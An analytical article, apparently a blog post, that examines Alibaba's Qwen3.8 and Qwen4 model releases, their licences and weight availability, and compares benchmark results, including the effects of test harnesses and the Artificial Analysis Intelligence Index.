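The benchmark table in Qwen's model card is headed "Qwen3.8-Max", the name of the hosted version. Nearly all the tests could run on text alone, so the open weights may well score just as high, but anyone who wants to be sure would have to test them.

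The difference grew on 2 September, when Alibaba updated the hosted model after training it further on programming and office work, according to 钛媒体's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max*. Its score on Code Arena, a leaderboard for web programming, rose by 22 points to 1,691, which put it first. The article lists the API and three Alibaba apps as ways to use the new version but doesn't mention a download. If Alibaba published no new weights, the open copy of its flagship was up to date for only three weeks.

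Releasing a model openly does not require any of these omissions. Alibaba published the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B two days after the large August model, with its full capabilities, including vision. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December, also processes images and video, and its million-token window needs no extension. It is more complete in these respects than the August model, despite being much smaller.

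### The licence of Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba also attached more conditions to Qwen3.8-Max than to the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. It published the 27B model under Apache 2.0 but gave Max its own licence, which resembles the permissive MIT licence with two added conditions for bigger businesses.

Under the first, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently show the model's name in its interface. The second concerns competitors. A company that sells access to AI models, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs a separate licence from Qwen before any commercial use if its revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve consecutive months. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), this requirement doesn't apply to internal use.

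The $50 million threshold applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group. A large cloud company would therefore have to ask Qwen for permission even if its AI service had earned almost nothing. A start-up with $3 million in revenue could host the model for paying customers without asking. A bank with billions in revenue could also run the model on its own servers for its own staff without asking, because that use is internal.

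Two weeks later, Alibaba tightened the second condition for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, its preview of the Qwen4 design. The Qwen Community License on that model's Hugging Face page has no revenue threshold. Any firm that sells model access or a work assistant, or has an affiliate that sells either, needs permission for commercial use. The start-up with $3 million in revenue would now need permission. The licence exempts several kinds of product, such as translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside products that mainly do something else.

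The Next Web raised a further problem for European users. The EU's AI Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties, but under one of its recitals the exemption does not cover components that their makers monetise. A licence that obliges some companies to negotiate with Alibaba may count as monetisation.

Large Qwen models had custom terms before 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered Qwen2.5-72B, required companies to request a licence for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Hardly any company is that large, whereas the 2026 terms affect model hosts, which are far more common and compete directly with Alibaba's cloud. Qwen4-35B-A3B has no such restriction, so rival hosts of any size may sell access to it.

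### Reversal, habit or delay

Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max three months after releasing those of the previous Max model. It may still release them, or it may have abandoned a new policy of openness or returned to its practice before August.

Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen4-Max on Hugging Face by 6 December, 20 days after launch. The Qwen4 collection there held only the small model, according to PyTorchKR's post on Qwen4-35B-A3B. This may be only a delay, since 20 days is not long and Alibaba has never ruled out a release. But the wait was already more than twice as long as for Qwen3.8-Max. In August, Alibaba announced on launch day that it would open the weights and said which week to expect them, while in November it promised to open only other models. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* describes these as the "small and mid-size" models of the series, which hardly fits a model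 with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Alibaba also has no record of releasing a Max model's weights late. When it called Qwen3.8-Max the first open model of its class, Qwen2.5-Max was more than 18 months old and had long ceased to be competitive. Alibaba still hadn't released that model's weights, though it had little to lose by doing so. It could still release Qwen4-Max's weights later, but little in its record suggests that it will.

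The word "reversal" is correct if it means only that Alibaba opened one Max but not the next. A reversal of policy would imply that Alibaba had decided in August to publish its flagships from then on, and a single release is thin evidence of that. Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B within three weeks, under a more permissive licence than that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If it had since turned against openness in general, we would also expect the smaller models to come late, under stricter terms, or not at all. The lack of a base version of Qwen4-35B-A3B is, however, a small step away from openness.

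A return to habit fits the evidence best. If so, Qwen4-Max should stay closed while smaller models follow within weeks, and so far this has happened. Qwen4-35B-A3B came 18 days after Qwen4-Max, close to the gap of about two weeks between Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On this reading, the exception that needs explaining is Alibaba's opening of Qwen3.8-Max in August, not its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

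In 2025 and early 2026, Alibaba kept its Max models closed but published the weights of models with 235 and 397 billion parameters, which were large enough to compete with closed models. In the spring of 2026, it published no weights for models above 35 billion parameters. The Qwen4 releases so far look like those from that spring. Qwen4 is also the first of the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen4 generations to begin with a closed model.

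Alibaba's next releases should show which of its earlier release patterns it has returned to. The "mid-size" models it has promised could have 27 billion parameters or well over 100 billion. A Qwen4 model of a few hundred billion parameters under Apache 2.0 would restore the arrangement of early 2026, with a closed Max and a strong open model not far below it. If Alibaba publishes only models of about 35 billion parameters or less, the public will be able to download less of Qwen4 than of Qwen3 or Qwen3.5, even though the Max model is closed in all three.

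## Alibaba's scores for three generations of the 35B-A3B model

Alibaba published a 35B-A3B model three times in 2026, in the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen4 generations. The three models are roughly the same size, apart from the lookup table in the Qwen4 model, so higher scores should come mostly from better training and a better design.

Alibaba measured most of the available scores itself, and chose which to publish and which rival models to show beside its own. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it makes the conditions of each test as important as the result.

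### What the coding tests measure

Most of these tests are agentic benchmarks, in which the model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that carries out its commands, returns the output and enforces limits on time and length. Each agentic score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

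SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the original report and the project's code from before the developers fixed it, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, to check whether the problem is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. A score of 70.0 means that it solved 350 of the 500 problems.

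The fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on some of them. SWE-bench Multilingual works the same way, with 300 problems in nine other programming languages, including Java and Rust. SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder problems.

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI models complete tasks on a command line, where people control a computer by typing. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as setting up a server or recovering lost data. AI Productivity's *Qwen3.6-35B Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro* explains that the commands have to work, not merely look like working code. A script checks the machine at the end and marks each task as either a pass or a fail.

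NL2Repo gives the model an empty folder and a long written specification, from which it has to build a complete Python library. The benchmark then runs the tests from the real library that the specification describes on the model's code. The score is the average share of those tests that pass, so a score of 30 could come from many partly working libraries and hardly any finished ones.

DeepSWE and FrontierCode appear only in the Qwen4 results. 智东西 labels both as software engineering tests, which is too broad to explain what one point on either is worth. Their scores are useful for ranking models that took the same version, and for little else. (The "AA" in FrontierCode-AA presumably refers to the testing company Artificial Analysis.)

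### From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6

Alibaba Cloud published its results for the first two models side by side in April, in the launch post for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The post also has scores for the dense Qwen3.5-27B.

| Test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Change | Dense Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.4 | +3.4 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.3 | 67.2 | +6.9 | 69.3 |
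| SWE-bench Pro | 44.6 | 49.5 | +4.9 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5 | 51.5 | +11.0 | 41.6 |
| NL2Repo | 20.5 | 29.4 | +8.9 | 27.3 |
| SkillsBench | 4.4 | 28.7 | +24.3 | 27.2 |
| Claw-Eval, average | 65.4 | 68.7 | +3.3 | 64.3 |
| Claw-Eval, all three attempts | 51.0 | 50.0 | −1.0 | 46.2 |

The newer model scored higher on every test of programming itself. Its least impressive gain was on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 17 more of the 500 problems, and some of that could be luck. On Terminal-Bench, it completed about ten more of the 89 tasks. Alibaba averaged that score over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck, but 89 tasks are still a small sample of what people do on a command line.

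Alibaba's SWE-bench Verified score of 70.0 for the older model, measured with an internal harness, has some outside support. Codesota's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, a page in a collection of benchmark results, lists 69.2. Wizwand's *Agentic on SWE Verified OpenHands* lists the same score for a run with OpenHands, an open-source harness, though the two sites may be repeating a single measurement. The 0.8-point gap is only four problems, so the change of harness seems to have had very little effect on this score.

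Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, going from 85.3 to 85.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 90.2 to 90.0 on the Chinese exam C-Eval. We would expect this if Alibaba had kept a similar base model and focused on the later training, where a model learns to use tools and write programs. Changes in tool use outside programming were also uneven. The newer model's score rose from 27.0 to 37.0 on MCPMark, which tests work with connected services such as GitHub, but fell by almost two points on both Tool Decathlon and TAU3-Bench.

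Alibaba wrote that the new model beat the dense Qwen3.5-27B on "several key coding benchmarks". It did, but the dense model scored higher on all three versions of SWE-bench. Someone choosing between them in April would have found the new model faster, because it has fewer active parameters, but slightly worse at repairing existing code.

The jump on SkillsBench from 4.4 to 28.7 probably exaggerates the model's improvement more than any other result in the table. The dense Qwen3.5 model scored 27.2, and the gap between the two Qwen3.5 models was smaller on every other coding test. Alibaba ran SkillsBench through OpenCode, another outside harness. A likely explanation for the 4.4 is that the older 35B model often failed to issue commands in the form OpenCode required. If so, Qwen3.6 fixed a real problem, but it did not become six times as skilled.

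Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B shows a similar oddity in the same post. It scored 34.2 on Terminal-Bench, not far below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 40.5, but only 17.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where the Qwen model scored 70.0. Gemma may be bad at repairing large projects. But Alibaba ran SWE-bench in its own harness, which offers a command line and a file editor, and had a strong incentive to make sure its own models worked well with it. Comparisons between two Qwen models are therefore safer than comparisons between a Qwen model and another company's.

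On Claw-Eval, the new model's average score rose, but the share of tasks it passed on all three attempts fell by a point. It was no more dependable, which matters to anyone who wants to run it unattended.

Alibaba also reported results on QwenWebBench, a test it described as internal, in which an AI judge rates web pages and games that models have programmed. The rating rose from 978 to 1,397. On the usual scale for such ratings, the newer model would win about 92% of direct comparisons, but outsiders could not repeat the test. Alibaba also corrected some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and retested all the models on the corrected set. The correction was sensible, but it means that Alibaba's SWE-bench Pro scores are not comparable with those that other labs publish.

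### Two Terminal-Bench scores for one model

Alibaba reported a score of 51.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.0. AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that the model scored 24.6%, plus or minus 3.2 points, on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The 27-point gap is more than eight times that margin, so chance cannot explain it.

The leaderboard entry combines the model with little-coder, a harness from outside Alibaba. Alibaba used Terminus 2, a harness from the makers of Terminal-Bench that gives the model little more than a terminal window to type into.

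A harness can change a score in several ways. If a program prints ten thousand lines of errors, one harness may pass them all to the model and fill up its context window, while another may truncate them and drop the line the model needs. If the model formats a command incorrectly, one harness may return an explanation of the error, while another may end the attempt. Some harnesses also prompt the model to check its work before it stops.

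OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how large these effects can be. The Hugging Face article *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* collects four of its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Harness | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool | 49.6% |
| OpenHands | 41.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 35.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 33.9% |

The best harness solved nearly 50% more tasks than the worst. The article's author wanted to train Qwen3.6-27B to work better in particular harnesses, which makes sense only if a model's skill with a harness is partly separate from its programming ability.

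But the harness may not account for all 27 points. Alibaba also gave the model generous conditions: three hours per task, 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and a context window of 256,000 tokens. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own time limit, often well under an hour, which the public leaderboard normally enforces. A model that took 90 minutes to solve such a task would pass in Alibaba's run but fail on the leaderboard.

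GPT-5's results give some reason to suspect that this mattered. It scored 35.2% with the Terminus 2 harness, while Alibaba reported 51.5% for its small Qwen3.6 model with the same harness. Qwen3.6 is about eight months newer and may be better at these tasks. But a 16-point lead for a model with 3 billion active parameters would be less surprising if it also had more time and a faster machine. Compressing the weights could also matter. To find out how much each factor contributed, someone would have to change one at a time, using the same files.

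Rankings on the public leaderboard need the same care. AI Productivity presented the 24.6% as a victory over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 19.6% in Gemini CLI, Google's own command-line tool. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B*, a page comparing Alibaba's older coding model with rivals, lists 33% for a Google model dated 5 June 2025, which, judging by its date, should be Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small Qwen model's score is clearly lower than that. The other celebrated victory was over Qwen3-Coder-480B, which scored 23.9% with Terminus 2. That lead of 0.7 points is well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI lists a higher score of 27% for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

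Alibaba's 51.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can be compared with its 40.5% for Qwen3.5 because it measured both under the same conditions, and the 11-point gain is fair evidence of progress. Qwen3.6's other score, 24.6%, is a warning to developers who expect the model to finish half of its tasks in whatever coding tool they use.

### From Qwen3.6 to Qwen4

Alibaba changed most of its benchmarks between April and December, so the change from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Qwen4-35B-A3B is much harder to measure than the one before it. The main coding benchmark with a score for both models is NL2Repo. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 29.4, and 智东西 reports 51.7 for Qwen4-35B-A3B. If both models took the same tests, the libraries written by the new model pass about half of the hidden tests on average, up from less than a third.

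They may not have been the same. 智东西 gives version numbers for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench but none for NL2Repo, and does not name the harness. In April, Alibaba wrote that "others are evaluated via Claude Code", Anthropic's programming tool, with a limit of 900 turns. The word "others" implies an exception, which the note doesn't identify. Even if Alibaba used Claude Code again in December, Anthropic updates that tool often, so the model may have had better instructions and tools.

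The whole increase is 22.3 points. GPT-5's Terminal-Bench score differed by almost 16 points between harnesses, so a change of set-up could in principle explain much of this. But the pace of improvement is plausible, because the score rose by 8.9 points in the less than two months between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, and Alibaba then had more than seven months to work on the next model and gave it a new architecture. The gain is most likely real and large, but its exact size is very uncertain until someone runs both models under the same set-up.

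The Terminal-Bench scores of Qwen4-35B-A3B and its predecessor can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Unsloth gives Qwen4-35B-A3B a score of 21.2 on version 4.1, while its predecessor scored 51.5 on version 2.0, so the lower number doesn't show that the model got worse. Epoch AI lists a best score of 85% on version 2.0, which left little room to separate the strongest models.

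The generations can be compared indirectly on terminal work through Alibaba's dense 27B models. On version 2.0, Qwen reported 59.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, according to the Hugging Face article on harness fluency. That is about eight points above Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with Terminus 2 used for both. On version 4.1, Qwen4-35B-A3B beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B is probably at least as good at terminal work as Qwen3.6-27B, and if so, Qwen4-35B-A3B is better than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though this comparison doesn't show by how much.

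GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is also on both lists, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 86.0 on it in April. But GPQA tests knowledge and reasoning, not programming, so it cannot substitute for a programming benchmark.

### The models Alibaba compared with Qwen4-35B-A3B

Alibaba published the Qwen4 model's results on 12 tests and compared them with those of three other models. One was Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model from August that many developers considered the best of its size. Another was Inkling 2 Mini, an open model released on 21 November by Thinking Machines Lab, the American company co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The largest was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the August preview of the Qwen4 design.

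Qwen4-35B-A3B led Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of the 12 tests. This result is stronger than in April, when the 35B model still lost to an older dense model on every version of SWE-bench. Buyers no longer need the slower dense design to get the better scores, at least on the tests that Alibaba selected. The count of wins treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of twelve points.

The new model beat Inkling 2 Mini on 11 tests and tied it on one, according to 智东西. The Gemma results from April are a reason for some caution, since a near-perfect record against another company's model could mean either that Qwen4 is better at almost everything or that the test conditions suited it more.

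The comparison with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is more informative, because both models come from Alibaba and the smaller one doesn't always win:

| Test | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| NL2Repo | 51.7 | Lower |
| HealthBench Professional (medical reasoning) | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 16.1 | 27.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 21.2 | Higher |

The small model scored higher than the larger Flash-Next on six of the 12 tests. Each model led on two of the four coding tests in the table, but Flash-Next led by wider margins. The small model's lead on DeepSWE was 3.1 points, or about 5% of Flash-Next's score. On FrontierCode, Flash-Next led by 11 points, scoring two-thirds higher than the small model. Flash-Next also did better on APEX Agents v1.1, a test of professional tasks, and on GPQA.

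This pattern may be due to difficulty. The small model scores lowest on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.1, and careful training may teach a small model to do routine programming well while larger models still do better on the hardest problems. This fits the scores, but two tests on each side are too few to establish it. Alternatively, Alibaba may have trained the small model more heavily on tasks resembling those in DeepSWE and NL2Repo. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but someone with the weights could try new tasks of varying difficulty that neither model had seen.

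Press coverage tended to emphasise the model's wins. 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, lists DeepSWE, NL2Repo, HealthBench Professional and the video test VideoIndex as benchmarks where the model beat both the larger Qwen3.8-Flash and Inkling 2 Mini. Its headline credits the model with outperforming the hundred-billion-parameter class. 智东西 used a similar headline but gave the FrontierCode scores further down the article, and those are the most relevant for anyone considering the small model for difficult programming.

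### The missing predecessor

Alibaba's comparison seems to leave out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the previous generation. Both Chinese reports describe results against the three models above, but neither gives one against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In April, however, Alibaba printed the new model's scores beside its predecessor's.

Including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would probably have made Qwen4 look better, so Alibaba is unlikely to have left it out to avoid an unflattering comparison. The model was almost eight months old, and in Alibaba's own April figures it trailed dense models of 27 billion parameters on much of the coding work. Qwen3.8-27B was a harder comparison, and most potential users were already running it.

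Still, the omission makes it hard for a company with a product built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to tell what it would gain by moving to the new model, which has the same number of active parameters and should run at a similar speed. The new model's lead over Qwen3.8-27B on ten tests doesn't show that gain. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the new architecture, because Qwen3.8-27B is dense and belongs to a different generation.

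Alibaba has published the weights of both models, so an outside group could produce the missing numbers by running them on DeepSWE v1.1 or NL2Repo with the same harness and limits. It could also run the new model on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the April conditions, which would give a score directly comparable with 40.5 and 51.5.

Such a test would also have to fix the amount of reasoning. Qwen4-35B-A3B has three levels of reasoning effort, low, high (the default) and xhigh, and users can also turn reasoning off. According to Unsloth's guide to the model, Qwen suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning and another 131,072 for the final response on agentic tasks. In April, Alibaba limited each response on Terminal-Bench to about 80,000 tokens in total.

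These allowances are far more than some home set-ups can hold. The recipe for running the model on an RTX 5090 sets a cache of 32,768 tokens, which would fit only an eighth of the suggested reasoning even if it held nothing else. A user could choose the low setting instead, but Unsloth warns that this doesn't always save time on long tasks, because the model fails more often and has to try again.

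## Independent tests and the distance between the two models

Artificial Analysis, an outside company, has tested both Qwen4 models. It gives every model the same tests, so Alibaba could not choose the benchmarks or the rival models in the comparison. On its Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100, Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 and Qwen4-Max scores 43.

### How the Intelligence Index works

Version 5 of the index combines nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis gives these weights in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its method.

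| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for office assignments | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate business routines across online services | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long PDF documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Yes |
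| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research procedures on a command line | 70 | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, or admit to not knowing them | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

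The index is a weighted sum of test scores. For example, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, scores 31 on the index, 18 points more than its predecessor. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), its FrontierCode score rose from 5% to 25%. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so that 20-point rise added 3 points to the model's index score.

Five of the nine tests, with 60% of the total weight, use private questions. This is an advantage over a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, whose answers are online, because a lab can't train its model on questions it has never seen. The protection is weaker for a closed model, since the tester has to send the questions, though not the answers, to the maker's servers.

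Several of the tests give no credit for work that is nearly right. On FrontierCode, a code change scores zero if it fails any essential check, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the standard as whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. On AutomationBench, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a safety rule while doing it. This is one reason a good small model can score only 25 out of 100.

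Alibaba's own table for the small model includes FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench. Because the questions are private, Alibaba presumably couldn't run these tests without Artificial Analysis' help, so some of the scores it published may be outside measurements. These include one of the small model's least flattering results, a 16.1 on FrontierCode, where about 21 of its 132 changes were good enough to accept.

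AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percentage points of the index. Ten reward correct answers, and five reward a low hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would still get the full five. Inkling 2 Small's hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, which added 1.7 points to its index score, while its accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which added 0.2. The reward makes sense because most people would rather have a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know, but a higher index score does not always mean that a model can do more.

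Small differences on the index mean little. CritPt has only 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so solving four more problems adds one point to the index. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, which reduces the effect of luck between runs but not the effect of which 40 problems the test contains. A five-point gap is much harder to explain by chance, because chance would have to raise one model's score on several tests.

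### The small model's score and its cost

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 at "xhigh", its highest reasoning setting. According to 智东西, this was the best result of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, and of any with fewer than 5 billion active parameters. The table shows it with some of its neighbours and the larger Qwen models. A dash marks a figure missing from the published comparisons used here.

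| Model | Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 20 | $3.53 | 38.2 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | $0.59 | 9.0 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 | – | – |
| Ling-3.2-air (124 billion parameters) | 23 | – | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (xhigh) | 25 | $0.55 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | $0.15 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max, September version | 34 | $10.03 | 43.3 |
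| Qwen4-Max | 43 | – | – |

The five-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B supports Alibaba's main claim about the small model. In Alibaba's own tests, the small model beat the older dense model on 10 of 12 benchmarks, and it also wins on a set of tests Alibaba didn't choose. But its default setting is one level below xhigh, so people who don't change it should expect somewhat weaker results.

The new model costs $0.55 per task, about a sixth of the $3.53 for Qwen3.8-27B. Artificial Analysis calculates this from the prices of input and output tokens, weighting each test as in the index. The figure therefore applies to people who use the model through a paid API. Those who run it at home pay for the computer and electricity instead.

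Most of that money pays for input tokens. In an agentic test, the harness resends the whole history of the task to the model at every step, as The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* explains for a similar benchmark. A model that takes 60 steps therefore processes the first instruction 60 times. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* reports that the September version of the older flagship used 14.6 billion input tokens, nearly a hundred times its 151 million output tokens. Hosts charge much less for input that is still cached from a recent request, so the size of that discount can affect the total cost more than the price of output tokens.

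Qwen4-35B-A3B compares less favourably on cost per task when closed models are included. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores three points higher and costs 15 cents per task, just over a quarter as much as the Qwen model. On these figures, someone who only wants cheap answers from a remote server has little reason to choose Qwen4-35B-A3B. Its advantages, such as privacy, offline use and the freedom to retrain it, come from its open weights.

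### Inkling 2 Mini, the nearest American rival

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, when it was already 21 November in China. Like Qwen4-35B-A3B, it has an Apache 2.0 license and a context window of a million tokens. It accepts text and images, while the Qwen model also accepts video.

Inkling is a looped transformer, which means it sends each token through some of its layers more than once. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times for every token. The model has 26 billion parameters and uses 3.1 billion different ones per token, but the repeated passes make it do as much computation as if it used 5.4 billion. Looping gets more use out of a small set of weights but requires more computation per token, while Alibaba's n-gram table adds many weights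 and hardly any computation.

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, 38% more than the 110,000 of Qwen3.8-27B, for the same score. Both claims can be true if Thinking Machines was comparing the model with a version of itself without the loop. Inkling was still about four times as fast as Qwen3.8-27B and cost about a sixth as much, because each token needs much less computation.

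Inkling 2 Mini also shows how quickly small open models are overtaken. At its launch, Thinking Machines reported that it led all open models under 100 billion parameters on DeepSWE v1.1, solving 48.2% of tasks. Two weeks later, Alibaba reported 61.8% for Qwen4-35B-A3B on the same version. Each company published its own model's figure, so some of the 13.6-point gap could come from differences in the test harness. The index, which compares the two under one tester's conditions, also ranks Qwen4-35B-A3B higher. The two models cost nearly the same.

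### Why scores from different versions do not mix

In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model", since it was only a point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. By November its score was 20 because Artificial Analysis had replaced the test.

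The score of 52 comes from version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the nine tests used in that version. Version 5 dropped five of them, including the science questions of GPQA Diamond and a test of reasoning over long texts, and uses new editions of the other four. The company made these changes in steps. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had little room left to improve on it, and gave more weight to private tests. The next update, which Artificial Analysis announced on X, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and added AutomationBench.

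On version 5 of the test, Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, leads Qwen3.8-27B, a free model from August, by 23 points. The scores of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B and 43 for Qwen4-Max come from different versions, so they can't be compared directly. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, avoids mixing versions by listing a model as "N/A" until it has a version 5 score, even if it had one on version 4.3.2.

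In a minor update on 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers. Scores rose slightly, while the rankings stayed much the same. This may be why The Decoder reported a score of 56 for Qwen3.8-Max that month, while 58 also appeared in the press.

The scores in the table above have a similar but smaller problem. Artificial Analysis was using version 5.0.1 of its index on 5 November and has since moved to 5.0.2. The visible changes are that Terminal-Bench went from version 4.0 to 4.1 and FrontierCode was renamed FrontierCode-AA, with the same version number. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so a model that scored ten points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1 would lose one point overall.

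Some evidence suggests that the update had little effect. Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B all scored 20 on both 20 November and 4 December, and GPT-6 Luna stayed at 28. Either Artificial Analysis used the same version on both dates, or the update changed these four scores by less than about a point. Qwen4-Max's score could have changed more, because it solves more Terminal-Bench tasks and so has more points to lose on that test. But even a 20-point change there would shift its total by only two points. Scores from 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 can therefore be compared when the gap is large, but not when it is as small as 25 versus 26.

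### How far the small model trails Qwen4-Max

On the index, Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 18 points below Qwen4-Max. That gap is twice Qwen4-Max's nine-point improvement over Alibaba's previous flagship, the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 34.

It is also nine points behind the older flagship. The downloadable copy of that flagship dates from August, before the September update, so it may score a little below 34, but it would have to score much lower to fall behind the small model. For organisations with the servers to run it, the August release is probably still the strongest open Qwen model on text tasks. The December release is the better choice for people with one graphics card, who can't run the larger model.

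Alibaba's figures for DeepSWE v1.1 suggest a smaller distance. Qwen4-Max solved 75.7% of the software tasks, according to Stan, and the small model solved 61.8%. That gap of about 14 percentage points is modest for a model with about one twenty-fourth of the active parameters. The gap looks larger when failures are compared, since the small model would leave about 38 of every 100 tasks unsolved and the flagship about 24. A developer who has to repair every failed attempt would do over 50% more repair work with the small model.

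An advantage of this comparison is that Alibaba reported both scores on the same version of the test. It is reliable only if Alibaba also used the same harness, time limits and reasoning effort for both models. The launches were 18 days apart, so a large change in set-up is less likely than between Alibaba's April and December tests.

The small model gets 82% of the flagship's score on DeepSWE but only 58% of it on the index. (These percentages are only a rough guide, since an index score of 40 doesn't mean twice the capability of a 20.) The difficulty of the tests probably explains part of the difference. When a small model can already solve most of a test, a better model has little room to score higher. For example, the older Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max scored 52 and 58 on the August index, but they are 14 points apart on the harder version 5. Alibaba's September update to Max may account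 for some of that increase.

Knowledge is another likely reason. AA-Omniscience and half of HLE-Diamond test what a model knows, and a model with 2.4 trillion parameters can store many more facts than one with 35 billion. A programming test requires less stored knowledge, because the model can read the code in front of it and run it. If this explanation is right, the small model should come closest to Max on tasks that supply all the necessary information, and fall furthest behind when it has to answer from memory. Comparing the two models' scores on each test would check this, but the overall index score does not show them. Users can help the small model by giving it documents or a search tool.

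Terminal-Bench can't yet provide a third measurement of the gap between the two models, because Alibaba reported their scores on different versions. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on version 4.0, and the small model scored 21.2 on version 4.1. The new version may have different tasks or limits, and nobody has shown how much the change affects scores. Running Qwen4-Max on version 4.1 would make the scores comparable, and Artificial Analysis needs that result for its current index.

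### Qwen4-Max among its rivals

Artificial Analysis gives Qwen4-Max a score of 43, up from 34 for Qwen3.8-Max, which is a considerable gain for three months. The median is 44 among the models that Artificial Analysis considers comparable to Qwen3.8-Max. If that group is also the right comparison for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba has caught up with the typical commercial model in its class, but it hasn't reached the top.

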